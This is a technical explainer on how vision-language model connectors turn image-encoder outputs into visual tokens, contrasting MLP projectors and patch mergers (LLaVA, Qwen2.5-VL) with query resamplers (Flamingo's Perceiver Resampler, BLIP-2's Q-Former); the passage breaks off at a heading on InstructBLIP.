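# MLP projectors and query resamplers in vision-language models: what their visual tokens encode

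## What does the connector in a vision-language model do?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text. Developers usually build one from two existing networks: an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of vectors, and a large language model, which continues a text. The encoder's vectors are the wrong length for the language model, and a language model trained only on text has not learned to use them. A smaller network between the two, the connector, converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model can use. The vectors it passes to the language model are called visual tokens, and the term also covers their later states inside the language model.

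Some connectors convert each small square of the image separately, so every visual token comes from a known place in the picture. Others use a fixed set of trained vectors, each of which gathers information from the whole image to produce a token that doesn't correspond to any single square.

### From pixels to patch embeddings

LLaVA-1.5, an open model from *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), is a convenient example. It is old, but researchers still build on it, and much of the work on visual tokens uses it. Its image encoder is the large version of CLIP for images of 336 by 336 pixels. CLIP is a network that learned to match pictures with their captions. The language model is Vicuna, and the connector is a two-layer network.

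CLIP's encoder is a Vision Transformer, the design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). It cuts an image of height H and width W into square patches of side P, which gives HW/P² patches. An image of 336 by 336 pixels, cut into patches of 14 by 14, gives a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches. Each patch starts as a list of 588 numbers, three colour values for each of its 196 pixels. A linear map turns the list into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and the encoder adds a second vector that marks the patch's position in the grid. The encoder also inserts one extra vector, the class token, into the sequence to represent the whole image.

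A vector that represents something in this way, whether a patch or a word, is an embedding. The 576 embeddings then pass through a stack of 24 layers, and the vector that comes out at a patch's position is what "patch embedding" will mean from here on. (Dosovitskiy and colleagues used the term for the vector that goes in.)

Each layer has a small feed-forward network, which processes every position separately, and an attention step, which moves information between positions. Attention first computes a query, a key and a value vector from each position's current state. The dot product of one position's query with each position's key gives a score. A softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to one, and the position that supplied the query receives the weighted sum of the values. This is usually written as softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M)V, where d is the dimension of a key vector and M is a mask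 that can block certain pairs. In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence. In cross-attention, the queries come from one set of vectors and the keys and values from another, so the first set collects information from the second.

### A patch embedding is about more than its patch

The image encoder uses no attention mask, so every patch can attend to every other patch from the first layer on. After two dozen layers, a patch embedding describes more than its own 14 by 14 pixels. It also has room for more information, since 1,024 numbers replace the original 588 pixel values.

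In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier to predict an image's category from a single patch embedding, using several encoders. For OpenCLIP-B, a smaller open relative of LLaVA's encoder, a randomly chosen ordinary patch embedding gave the right category out of a thousand 59% of the time. The class token, which is meant to represent the whole image, reached 76%. A random square of a photograph very often shows grass or wall, so most of the 59% accuracy must have depended on information from elsewhere in the picture.

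Darcet, Oquab and colleagues reported in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) that about 2% of the patch embeddings in DINOv2, an encoder trained without captions, have a norm (vector length) roughly ten times that of the rest. These outliers are mostly in uniform background. A linear model could recover a patch's position from its embedding 41.7% of the time for ordinary patches but only 22.8% of the time for outliers, and it also reconstructed the outliers' pixels less well. However, classifying whole images by aircraft type was 79% accurate with outlier embeddings and 17% accurate with ordinary ones. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the encoder reuses patches with little content of their own to store information about the whole image.

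Baxevanakis and colleagues re-tested this in OpenCLIP-B and found the same broad pattern. Classifying images from outliers was 69% accurate, while reconstructing pixels from them produced far larger errors than it did for ordinary patches. The evidence on position is weaker than their summary suggests. Position predictions were further off on average for outliers than for ordinary patches, but they were exactly right slightly more often (8.2% against 6.8%), and both figures are low. Such vectors are rare in LLaVA-1.5. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) counted about three per image, out of 576 visual tokens, with norms more than two standard deviations above the mean.

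The layer a model takes its patch embeddings from also matters. CLIP's training compares only the class token with the caption and discards the final patch outputs, so it doesn't directly constrain what those outputs contain. *RA-ClipScore* (2026) cites several earlier studies reporting that spatial information survives in CLIP's intermediate layers but largely fades in the last one. *LoCo* (2026) identifies the last block as a major source of this problem, because its attention mixes regions and the rest of the block spreads global context further. LLaVA-1.5 takes its patch embeddings from the second-to-last layer, so they skip the last block but are still affected by mixing in the 23 layers before it.

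Some models do none of this processing before the language model. Fuyu has no image encoder and feeds raw patches through one linear map (Laurençon, Marafioti and colleagues, *Building and better understanding vision-language models*, 2024), so each visual token starts out encoding only its own patch. It also scored well below the best models of its size at the time.

### Into the language model

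The connector receives 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers and returns 576 vectors of 4,096, matching the width of the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna language model. This output width changes with the language model. *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes the same arrangement with a larger language model and vectors of 5,120. The connector has only about 21 million parameters, while the language model accounts for more than 95% of the full model's parameters.

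The language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector by looking up its row in an input embedding matrix, which has one row for each vocabulary entry. Visual tokens don't need this lookup because the connector already outputs them as vectors. They are placed in the sequence alongside the word embeddings, usually before the user's question.

A visual token does not have to resemble any row of that matrix. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) trained the first LLaVA in two stages. The first stage froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the connector, on 595,000 images with captions. The second trained the connector and the language model together on conversations about images. In both stages, the training loss covers only the words of the answer. By that standard, a visual token is good if it helps the language model produce the right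 caption or reply, and there may be many ways for it to do that without resembling a word.

Inside the language model, 32 layers process the joint sequence. At each position, every layer adds the outputs of attention and the feed-forward network to the old state, so the state at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and describes attention as moving information from one token's stream to another's. The connector's output therefore remains part of a visual token's state unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative.

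After the last layer, the model multiplies the state at the final position by a second matrix, the output or unembedding matrix, to get a score for every vocabulary entry. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next word. Elhage and colleagues warn against treating the unembedding as the inverse of the input embedding, so the model has two different tables that link vectors to words, one at the input and one at the output. Methods for reading visual tokens as words use one or the other. The logit lens, for instance, applies the output matrix to a state from the middle of the model.

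Laurençon and colleagues found in 2024 that most of the recent models joined the visual and text tokens into one sequence. Flamingo, an early model from DeepMind, instead keeps the visual tokens outside the text sequence and uses extra cross-attention layers inside the language model to draw information from them.

### Why a visual token cannot depend on a later question

The language model's attention, unlike the encoder's, is masked so that each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, because the model has to learn to predict a word without access to it. *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) gives the typical order of the input as system prompt, then visual tokens, then question. The visual tokens therefore cannot attend to the question. If a user submits the same photograph twice, once to ask about the colour of a car and once to ask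 how many people are in the street, all 576 visual tokens have the same states at every layer in both runs.

This follows from the architecture, but *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) also measured it by comparing the states of image tokens at layer 18 under different prompts, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Putting a question before the image changed the states noticeably. Their mean similarity to the states for the image alone was 0.86, and the lowest value was 0.62. Repeating the question after the image changed nothing further (a similarity of 1.000 to the states with the question only before the image). When the question came only after the image, the similarity to the states for the image alone was 0.91. Because of the mask, the question can't have caused that gap, which presumably comes from other text before the image, such as the system prompt.

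In the same experiments, putting the question before the image lowered accuracy. The proposed explanation is that a long run of image tokens then separates the question from the answer. *Seeing is Understanding* (2025) instead changes the attention mask. It treats the image tokens' lack of access to later text as a defect and proposes a form of attention that lets image and text tokens attend to each other.

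In the usual arrangement, visual tokens have to carry the information that any question might require. The model selects what is relevant afterwards, when attention at the text positions draws information out of the visual tokens.

Placing the image before the question is a convention. The first LLaVA was trained with the image placed at random before or after the first question, so anyone who studies the later states of visual tokens should check the prompt format. The connector's own output ignores the question only when the connector receives nothing but the image. *Compositional Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Large Multimodal Models* (2023) points out that InstructBLIP's connector also receives the text of the prompt. Its visual tokens therefore differ from question to question even before the language model processes them.

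### Three groups of connectors

An MLP projector is a connector that applies the same linear map or small feed-forward network to each patch embedding separately, so it returns as many vectors as it receives. MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, another name for a feed-forward network. LLaVA-1.5 uses an MLP projector.

Some connectors first join each block of adjacent patches, usually 2 by 2, into one longer vector and then apply the same kind of network. Qwen2.5-VL does this with a patch merger, and InternVL gets the same fourfold reduction in visual tokens with an operation called pixel shuffle.

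A query resampler has a fixed number of learned query vectors, which are the same for every image. Each query gathers information from all the image patches by cross-attention and becomes one visual token. Examples include the Q-Former in BLIP-2, the Perceiver Resampler in Flamingo and Idefics2, and the compressor in the first Qwen-VL.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, studied one model from each group and give their sizes for an image of 576 patches:

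| Model | Connector | Vectors in | Vectors out | Connector parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | MLP projector | 576 of width 1,024 | 576 of width 4,096 | 21 million |
| Qwen2.5-VL | patch merger | 576 of width 1,280 | 144 of width 3,584 | 45 million |
| Idefics2 | query resampler | 576 of width 1,152 | 64 of width 4,096 | 743 million |

The choice between connector designs usually depends on the token budget, which is the number of visual tokens per image, because every extra token adds computation in every layer of the language model. A query resampler fixes this budget in advance. Idefics2, for example, produces 64 tokens even from an image with about 77 times as many patches.

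Li and colleagues adopt an earlier classification that divides connectors into those that preserve the number of patch embeddings and those that compress it. This division is sensible for questions about compute, but it groups the patch merger with the query resampler, which is the wrong grouping for understanding what a visual token means. A merged token still comes from a known, fixed block of the image, so it has patch correspondence, as LLaVA's tokens do, but on a coarser grid. A token from a learned query has no such correspondence, because the query can attend to the upper left corner in one image and to the whole of the next.

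Patch correspondence identifies where a token comes from but not what it contains, because the encoder has mixed the patches before the connector receives them. It does let us test the idea that a token describes what is in its patch, and that idea can turn out to be false. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak et al., 2026) treats the content of visual tokens as an open question and checks its readings against the image. It draws a red box around the token's region and has GPT-5 judge whether the proposed words match what is there or elsewhere in the picture. This check would not work for a token from a query resampler, because nobody would know where to draw the box.

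## How does an MLP projector turn image patches into tokens?

An MLP projector, which handles each patch embedding separately, has no attention step, so no information passes between patches inside it.

### The two LLaVA projectors

The projector in the first LLaVA has one layer. Liu and colleagues multiply each patch embedding by a trained matrix:

hᵢ = W zᵢ

Here zᵢ is the i-th patch embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers, and hᵢ is the visual token. For a language model of width 4,096, W has 4,096 rows and 1,024 columns, or about 4.2 million weights. Each number in the token is a weighted sum of the 1,024 numbers in the patch embedding.

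LLaVA-1.5 adds a second layer, with a nonlinear function between the two:

hᵢ = W₂ GELU(W₁ zᵢ + b₁) + b₂

GELU multiplies each number x by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, so large positive numbers stay almost unchanged and large negative ones end up close to zero. W₁ has the same shape as the old W, W₂ is 4,096 by 4,096, and b₁ and b₂ each contain 4,096 numbers. The four together have 20,979,712 parameters, the 21 million mentioned earlier, and four fifths of these are in W₂.

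Without the GELU, a single matrix could replace the two layers. Liu and colleagues switched from a single matrix to the two-layer MLP because a similar change had helped in self-supervised learning, and it brought small gains on their three benchmarks.

### What each training stage changes

LLaVA is trained in two stages, and the image encoder stays frozen in both. The first stage trains only the projection matrix W, using the error on the caption, which is passed back through the frozen language model. Liu and colleagues compare this to training a "compatible visual tokenizer" for that model. The second stage trains the language model as well as W, with a learning rate a hundred times lower.

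LLaVA-1.5 follows the same plan, with 558,000 captioned images in the first stage and 665,000 instruction examples in the second. Liu and colleagues halved the first-stage learning rate because of the new MLP. *Imp* (2024), a project on small models for phones, describes the same division between the stages. Researchers still use the design as a baseline. For example, *OnceSelect* (2026), a method for choosing training data, starts from the trained LLaVA-1.5 projector and also keeps the encoder frozen.

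LLaVA's encoder never changes, so its patch embeddings are exactly CLIP's, and all the adaptation between vision and language has to happen in the projector or the language model. This separation is convenient for research, but many newer models also train the encoder, so it can adapt to the connector too. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes training only the connector at first, on about 67 billion tokens, and then training the whole model. Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Molmo and PixMo*, skip the connector-only stage and train everything from the start, with a learning rate over 30 times higher for the connector than for the encoder.

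### One function for every patch

Neither formula has a term for any other patch, so if the embedding of patch 7 changes, token 7 changes and the other 575 tokens stay the same. *TokenPacker* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) calls this a one-to-one transformation.

The projector also preserves the grid order: the encoder lists patches row by row, and the projector returns their tokens in the same order. Counting from zero, token 300 in LLaVA-1.5 comes from row 12, column 12 of the 24 by 24 grid, because 300 = 12 × 24 + 12. Its patch begins 168 pixels from the top and left edges. This position is the same in every image, so the design alone determines which patch each token comes from.

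However, the projector does not use the position i, so two patches with identical embeddings produce identical tokens wherever they are in the picture. The language model therefore has to get a token's position from what the encoder left in the patch embedding or from the token's place in the sequence. Sequence order is simple to use in LLaVA-1.5 because each row has 24 tokens, so the patch directly below is always 24 places later. In Qwen2-VL, images vary in size, so this offset is not fixed. *Qwen2-VL* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) instead gives each visual token separate position numbers for height and width inside the language model.

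A projector of this kind also can't drop a patch or combine it with another. The training set-up in *OnceSelect* pads every image to a square before encoding, so for a photograph twice as wide as it is high, half of the 576 tokens come from padding. The projector could at most turn them into vectors that the language model learns to ignore, but they would still take up places in the sequence. For LLaVA-1.5-HD, a higher-resolution variant, Liu and colleagues remove the padding in a step outside the projector. They also append a special token to each row because row lengths now vary.

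### When the projector loses nothing

A linear map from 1,024 to 4,096 numbers loses no information if its matrix has full rank, which here means that its 1,024 columns are linearly independent. Different patch embeddings then always give different tokens, and this formula recovers the original exactly:

zᵢ = (WᵀW)⁻¹ Wᵀ hᵢ

For example, the map from (x, y) to (x, y, x + y) outputs three numbers, but the third adds no information because it is the sum of the first two. Similarly, the extra width of LLaVA's tokens adds no information, and all the tokens of the first LLaVA lie in a 1,024-dimensional slice of the 4,096-dimensional space.

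Almost every matrix of this shape has full rank, but W may still shrink some directions so much that differences along them are lost to rounding.

The argument also doesn't apply directly to LLaVA-1.5, because GELU is not invertible. For example, inputs of −0.2 and about −1.63 both give about −0.084. But if W₂ has full rank, two different patch embeddings give the same token only if their GELU outputs match in all 4,096 hidden units. Each embedding has only 1,024 numbers to vary, so such a match is very unlikely, but the design doesn't rule it out.

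A map can change which embeddings are close to each other even if it loses no information. Li and colleagues, who measured what connectors do to real embeddings, distinguish these changes in geometry from strict loss.

### Invertible does not mean easy to use

At the start of training, W is a random matrix. It almost certainly has full rank, so the tokens it produces already contain all the information in the patch embeddings, but the language model can use almost none of it. The first training stage can only put this information about the image into a form the model can use, not add to it.

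Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make this distinction precise. Their example is an encrypted message. By Shannon's standard measure, the encrypted text and the plain text carry the same information about any question, because someone with unlimited computing power could turn one into the other. For any real reader, the plain text is far more useful. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set V of predictors that the reader is able to use:

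I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average error any predictor in V can achieve when predicting Y from X, where the error is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the correct answer. H_V(Y) is the same quantity without access to X. Processing X can never increase Shannon information, but it can increase I_V, as decryption does. In a vision-language model, X would be the visual tokens, Y the correct answer, and V the predictions the language model can make.

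In *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024) showed the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 photographs from ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, and asked what object was in each. The model named the right category 22.8% of the time. A linear classifier trained on the average of the model's last-layer states reached 77.1%, so most of the information needed to identify the objects had survived through the language model.

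Zhang and colleagues then trained only the projector on ImageNet, with the category name as the text to generate. Accuracy rose to 85.7%, about the same as a linear classifier on CLIP's output (85.2%). Since the encoder and language model were unchanged, the patch embeddings must already have contained enough information to separate the categories, and the language model could name them once it received different vectors.

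The starting figure of 22.8% somewhat exaggerates the gap, because an answer counted only if it included the exact category name, and training on ImageNet also teaches a model which names the test expects. Zhang and colleagues removed much of this difficulty in another test by picking the most probable of the thousand names, but the best version of that method still reached only 47.6%.

### The patch merger

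One token per patch becomes expensive for large images. Qwen2-VL and its successor Qwen2.5-VL reduce the number fourfold with a patch merger. *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives the steps:

1. Divide the grid of patch embeddings into blocks of 2 by 2.
2. Join the four embeddings in each block end to end. Each has 1,280 numbers, so the joined vector has 5,120.
3. Apply the same two-layer MLP to every joined vector. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the result is a token of 3,584 numbers.

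A 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches thus becomes a 12 by 12 grid of 144 tokens. Wang and colleagues give the example of a smaller image, 224 by 224 pixels, whose 256 patches the merger turns into 64 tokens. Markers for the start and end of the image bring the total to 66. The MLP is larger than LLaVA's because its input is five times as wide. If its hidden layer has 5,120 units, its two matrices contain 44.6 million weights, which agrees with the 45 million that Li and colleagues report for the connector.

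The merger processes each block separately, as LLaVA's projector does with each patch. A token depends only on the four embeddings in its block, and the blocks keep their order. Each token corresponds to a 28-by-28-pixel area, and Qwen2.5-VL resizes the sides of every image to multiples of 28 so that the blocks fit exactly. The block boundaries don't depend on the image's content, so a letter that crosses one is split between tokens.

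As a toy example, suppose each patch embedding is a single number and the merger turns the four numbers in a block into two: their average and half the difference between the left and right columns.

| Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Average | Half of left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | −4 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

The first two blocks contain the same numbers in different corners, so their averages are equal. The second output separates them because each corner has its own place in the joined vector and so its own weights. The first and third blocks differ but give the same token, because there are only two outputs and neither captures the difference between top and bottom.

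The merger in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL must also map some different inputs to the same output, because it reduces 5,120 numbers to 3,584 and no continuous map of this kind can keep all possible inputs distinct. The 3-billion-parameter version narrows the vector further, to 2,048, while the 72-billion-parameter version widens it to 8,192 and could in principle lose nothing. Whether a merger can be invertible thus depends on the width of the language model that receives its output. The practical loss may be much smaller than these widths suggest, since neighbouring patches tend to resemble each other and their joined vectors probably don't spread over all 5,120 dimensions.

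Li, Yuan and colleagues accept that the joining step keeps all the information but warn that it may destroy the structure of the features. Fang, Qin and colleagues (2026) write in *LLaVA-UHD v4* that it strictly preserves spatial structure. Both claims can be true if they concern different scales. Joining keeps the layout of the blocks but turns the arrangement within each block into an order of numbers in one long vector, which the MLP must learn to interpret.

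Qwen3-VL keeps the 2 by 2 merger and, according to *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, adds separate mergers for features from three other levels of the encoder. The model adds the outputs of these mergers to the visual tokens' states in the first three layers of the language model. Those states therefore include image information that was not in the main merger's output, which matters when reading them as words.

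### Pooling within small windows

Molmo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, also produces one token per 2 by 2 block, but it combines the patches by attention. The average of the four patch vectors serves as the query, and the four vectors supply the keys and values. A small MLP then converts the resulting weighted sum to the width of the language model. In their own comparison, Deitke and colleagues found that attention did slightly better than concatenating the vectors.

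The weights depend on the image, so pooling can give one patch almost no weight and another much more. The result doesn't depend on the order of patches within the window. In the toy example, the first two blocks would give the same result because they contain the same four numbers. In the real model, position information from the encoder may still make the corners distinguishable.

Molmo processes a reduced version of the whole image as well as enlarged sections of it, so the same place in the picture has a token in both the reduced version and an enlarged section. *Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the 2 by 2 windows for images and uses 3 by 3 windows for video frames.

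The connector in *TokenPacker* first makes a coarser copy of the feature grid, and each point in the copy then attends only to the region of the original grid it represents. *LLaVA-UHD v3* (2025) pools inside the encoder with weights that start almost equal, so the pooling is close to a plain average when training begins.

These connectors use cross-attention, as query resamplers do, but they restrict which patches each token can draw on. A resampler's learned queries can attend to every patch in the image, and Fang and colleagues observe that this discards explicit spatial correspondence. Whether a token corresponds to a known location depends more on which patches its query can attend to than on where the query comes from. A learned query limited to one 2 by 2 block of patches would still produce a token with a known location. Molmo's averaged query would lose that location if it could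 attend to the whole image, but its attention weights can shift a token's source only within a square of 28 by 28 pixels.

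## How do the Q-Former and the Perceiver Resampler build tokens from learned queries?

An MLP projector makes each token from a single patch or a small block of patches. A query resampler starts from learned queries and uses cross-attention to add image information to each one.

### Cross-attention with learned queries

Suppose the encoder returns N patch embeddings, z₁ to z_N, and the connector has K learned queries, q₁ to q_K. For query j and patch i, one step of cross-attention computes a score s, then a weight a, and finally the output h:

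sⱼᵢ = (W_Q qⱼ) · (W_K zᵢ) / √d

aⱼᵢ = exp(sⱼᵢ) / Σₘ exp(sⱼₘ)

hⱼ = Σᵢ aⱼᵢ W_V zᵢ

Training determines the queries and the three matrices. The length of a key vector is d. Each query's weights are positive and sum to one, so each output is a weighted average of all the linearly mapped image patches. There are K outputs regardless of N.

In a toy example, an image has four patches, with a dog in the top left, sky in the top right and grass in the bottom two. Each patch embedding has two numbers, one for dog and one for grass. The two learned queries are (1.95, 0) and (0, 1.39), and the example leaves out the matrices and the division by √d. With query 1, the dog patch scores 1.95 and the other three score 0. Since exp(1.95) is about 7 and exp(0) is 1, the weights are 7/10 for the dog patch and 1/10 for each of the others. With query 2, each grass patch scores 1.39, and exp(1.39) is about 4.

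| Patch | Content | Embedding | Weight from query 1 | Weight from query 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | dog | (1, 0) | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Top right | sky | (0, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bottom left | grass | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Bottom right | grass | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Token 1 is 0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) + 0.1 × (0, 1) = (0.7, 0.2). The same sum with token 2's weights gives (0.1, 0.8). Token 1 is mostly about the dog and token 2 mostly about the grass, but each contains some of both because a softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero.

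### Why the order of the patches doesn't matter

If the dog swaps places with the grass in the bottom right, the dog patch keeps its weight of 0.7, because its score depends only on its own embedding. The sum has the same four terms in a different order, so the tokens are still (0.7, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.8) and don't show that the dog has moved. Any rearrangement of any number of patches likewise leaves the tokens unchanged.

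If two patches swap places, the tokens from an MLP projector swap places too, and the language model can detect the change from their order. The order of a resampler's tokens only indicates which query produced each one.

*Set Transformer* (2018) pools a set of vectors by attention from k trained "seed vectors", usually with k = 1. *Efficient Transformers* (2020), a survey, describes this pooling layer as permutation invariant, meaning that reordering the input leaves the output unchanged, which is useful when the input has no order. For tasks that need several related outputs, such as dividing points into clusters, *Set Transformer* uses k seeds and then adds self-attention so that each output can depend on the others.

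The arrangement of an image matters, so the patch embeddings have to include the patches' positions. In the toy example, each embedding could have a third number, 0 for the top row and 1 for the bottom row, and both queries could have a zero in that place so that the weights don't change. The third number of token 1 would then be 0.2 when the dog is in the top left and 0.8 when it is in the bottom right. A resampler with no position encoding of its own can still use any positional information left in the encoder's output.

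### Flamingo's Perceiver Resampler

Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022), in *Flamingo*, gave their Perceiver Resampler 64 learned queries, which they call latents. Each latent has 1,536 numbers. The resampler has six layers and about 194 million parameters, and each layer does the following:

1. The latents supply the queries for an attention step. The keys and values come from the image features and from the latents themselves, joined into one list.
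2. The layer adds the result to each latent.
3. A feed-forward network processes each latent separately, and the layer adds that output as well.

Patches and latents share one softmax, so any attention weight on other latents leaves less for the image. The latents entering the first layer are the same for every image, so they contain no information about it. From the second layer on, they contain image information, so each latent can be updated using information from the others. Alayrac and colleagues found that including the latents in the keys and values worked slightly better than using the image features alone.

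A resampler's queries are strictly "content-agnostic", as Fang and colleagues describe them, only in the first layer. In later layers, a latent's query vector depends on the information the latent has already gathered, while the image features stay the same. A latent that gathered information about a face in one layer could give more weight to the area around the face in the next. Each of the six layers has 16 attention heads that compute separate sets of weights. A latent therefore uses 96 sets, and no single set shows where its final content came from.

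Flamingo's image encoder is a convolutional network, and each vector in its output grid serves the same purpose as a Vision Transformer's patch embedding. The resampler adds no encoding of positions in the grid. Alayrac and colleagues tried one and saw no improvement, probably because convolutional networks are known to include spatial information in their features. The resampler does add learned vectors for time, because Flamingo also accepts video and puts the features of all frames into one list. Without these vectors, a clip would give the same tokens played forwards or backwards. The resampler outputs 64 tokens for both a whole clip and a single image.

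Alayrac and colleagues also tried other connectors in their smallest model. The resampler scored 70.7 overall, compared with 66.6 for an MLP and 66.7 for an ordinary Transformer. Most of the gap between the MLP and the resampler came from image and video captioning. On the two image question-answering benchmarks, all three scored within about one point of each other.

### Gated cross-attention

In the language model's sequence, only a marker shows where each image belongs, and Flamingo's 64 visual tokens remain outside as a separate list. Alayrac and colleagues froze the language model and inserted new cross-attention layers between its existing layers. Here the text supplies the queries, and the visual tokens supply the keys and values. If y is the state at a text position and X is the list of visual tokens, a new layer computes:

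y ← y + tanh(α) · CrossAttention(y, X)

y ← y + tanh(β) · FeedForward(y)

The result then goes into the next frozen layer. The gates α and β are each a single trained number that starts at 0. Since tanh(0) = 0, the new layers contribute nothing at first, and the model's output is identical to the original language model's. α and β can still move away from 0 because tanh has a slope of 1 there, which gives them a training signal even while the other weights in the new layers receive none. Without the gating, the smallest model's overall score fell from 70.7 to 66.5, and training became unstable.

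The smallest Flamingo has a new layer before each of its 24 language-model layers, while the largest has one before every seventh of its 80. In the smallest model, putting a new layer before only every fourth layer made training 66% faster but lowered the score by 1.9 points.

In Flamingo, a mask limits each text position to the visual tokens of the most recent image before it. Information about earlier images can reach that position only through the text states that followed those images. Flamingo was trained on at most five images per sequence, but its accuracy still improved with up to 32 examples in the prompt.

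This design also limits what a researcher can examine. Every cross-attention layer uses the same 64 vectors, so Flamingo's visual tokens, unlike LLaVA's, don't change from layer to layer. To trace image information through the language model, a researcher has to look at the states of the text positions.

The training loss covers only the text, as in LLaVA. It is the negative log-probability of each text token, given the earlier text and images. The resampler learns to keep whatever lowers this loss, with no separate requirement for what any latent should contain.

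### The Q-Former in BLIP-2

In *BLIP-2*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) considered a text loss insufficient when both the image encoder and the language model stay frozen. They introduced the Q-Former (Querying Transformer) and trained it in two stages, the first without a large language model.

The Q-Former has 32 learned queries of 768 numbers each, and 188 million parameters. It starts from the weights of BERT-base, a text model with 12 blocks, and adds new cross-attention layers to every other block. In each block, self-attention lets the queries exchange information with one another and with any text. In the blocks with cross-attention, the queries then gather information from the patch embeddings. Text tokens skip that step, so they receive information about the image only through the queries.

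For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the large CLIP encoder returns 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers (256 patches and the class token). The Q-Former returns 32 vectors of 768 numbers, or 24,576 numbers in total, which is less than a tenth as many. Li and colleagues intend this bottleneck to make the queries extract the visual information relevant to the text.

### Three losses and their attention masks

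The first stage trains the Q-Former on 129 million captioned images, most of them from the web. For each web image, Li and colleagues generated ten captions with an earlier model, ranked these and the original caption by CLIP similarity to the image, and kept the best two, so the Q-Former learns largely from captions that another model wrote.

Three losses share the same weights but use different attention masks:

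| Loss | Task | Queries can attend to | Text can attend to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-text contrastive | pick out the right caption from a batch | queries | text |
| Image-grounded text generation (captioning) | predict the next word of the caption | queries | queries and earlier text |
| Image-text matching | decide whether image and caption belong together | queries and text | queries and text |

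The contrastive loss compares one caption vector with each of the 32 query outputs and takes the highest similarity as the score for the image-caption pair. Training raises this score for true pairs and lowers it for mismatched pairs from the same batch. An attention mask stops the queries and text from attending to each other, since caption information could otherwise leak into the query outputs.

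A query lowers this loss by encoding a summary that separates the image's own caption from the others. If only one caption in the batch mentions a dog, encoding "dog" may be enough, and the colour of the dog's collar adds little. Only the best-matching query counts towards each score, so the loss doesn't push all 32 queries to encode the same summary.

Captioning requires more detail. To predict "a dog with a red collar", the text positions must get "dog", "red" and "collar" from the queries, while "a" and "with" are fairly easy to guess from the other words. The loss therefore trains the queries to keep details that a caption mentions and that can't easily be predicted from the preceding words. Any query can hold a given detail, and several can share it, because every text position can attend to all 32.

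Li and colleagues tested this loss by leaving it out when they fine-tuned the model to match images with captions. Including it raised the share of images for which the right caption ranked first from 84.5% to 85.4%, and the share of captions for which the right image ranked first from 67.2% to 68.3%. These small gains are consistent with captioning making the queries keep more of what language describes, but they don't show what any single query contains.

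In the matching task, a classifier scores each of the 32 query outputs, and the average score determines whether the image and caption match. Some wrong captions are deliberately similar to the right one, so the general topic isn't enough to tell them apart. To reject "a dog with a blue collar", for example, the queries must encode the collar's actual colour. Since every query contributes to the average, training encourages all of them to capture such evidence.

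However, the queries can attend to the caption during image-text matching. A query can attend to the word "collar" in one block and then to the collar's patches in a later one. BLIP-2's language model never receives these outputs, because the queries run without text when they produce its input. That input may therefore lack a detail that a query can find only by using the caption, even though the same weights performed well at matching.

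None of the three losses requires the queries to reconstruct the original patches. If captions rarely mention the number of windows in a building, keeping that information does little to reduce the losses. Li and colleagues write that the Q-Former removes irrelevant visual information, but the losses don't penalise extra content, and a weighted average of patches may well include some. *DeCo* (2024) examines what the trained queries attend to, under the name "double abstraction".

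### Connecting the Q-Former to a language model

The second stage connects the Q-Former to a frozen language model. One linear layer converts each query output to the language model's width, and the 32 resulting tokens go in front of the text embeddings. The loss now measures only the error on the text.

BLIP-2 comes with two types of language model. OPT has a causal mask, so its states for the visual tokens cannot depend on a question that follows them. FlanT5 is an encoder-decoder model, and its encoder receives the visual tokens and the question together. The encoder has no causal mask, so its states for the visual tokens do depend on the question, even though the Q-Former's output doesn't.

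When Li and colleagues skipped the first stage, accuracy on visual questions was much lower with both types of language model. With OPT, accuracy also fell as training went on. They call this catastrophic forgetting, but OPT's weights were frozen, so the decline must have come from the vectors that OPT received.

Li and colleagues compare this shortened training to Flamingo's, which also relies on a text loss alone. Flamingo works, as do later resamplers with the same kind of loss, but Flamingo has billions of new parameters inside the language model and was trained on far more data. The BLIP-2 result therefore shows only that a text loss was not enough for a small connector between two frozen networks with BLIP-2's amount of training. Learned queries may not need the three extra losses in other settings.

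According to Fang and colleagues, MiniGPT-4 reuses BLIP-2's trained Q-Former, keeping it frozen and training only a linear layer after it. Any image information that BLIP-2's queries don't extract is therefore also missing from MiniGPT-4.

### InstructBLIP

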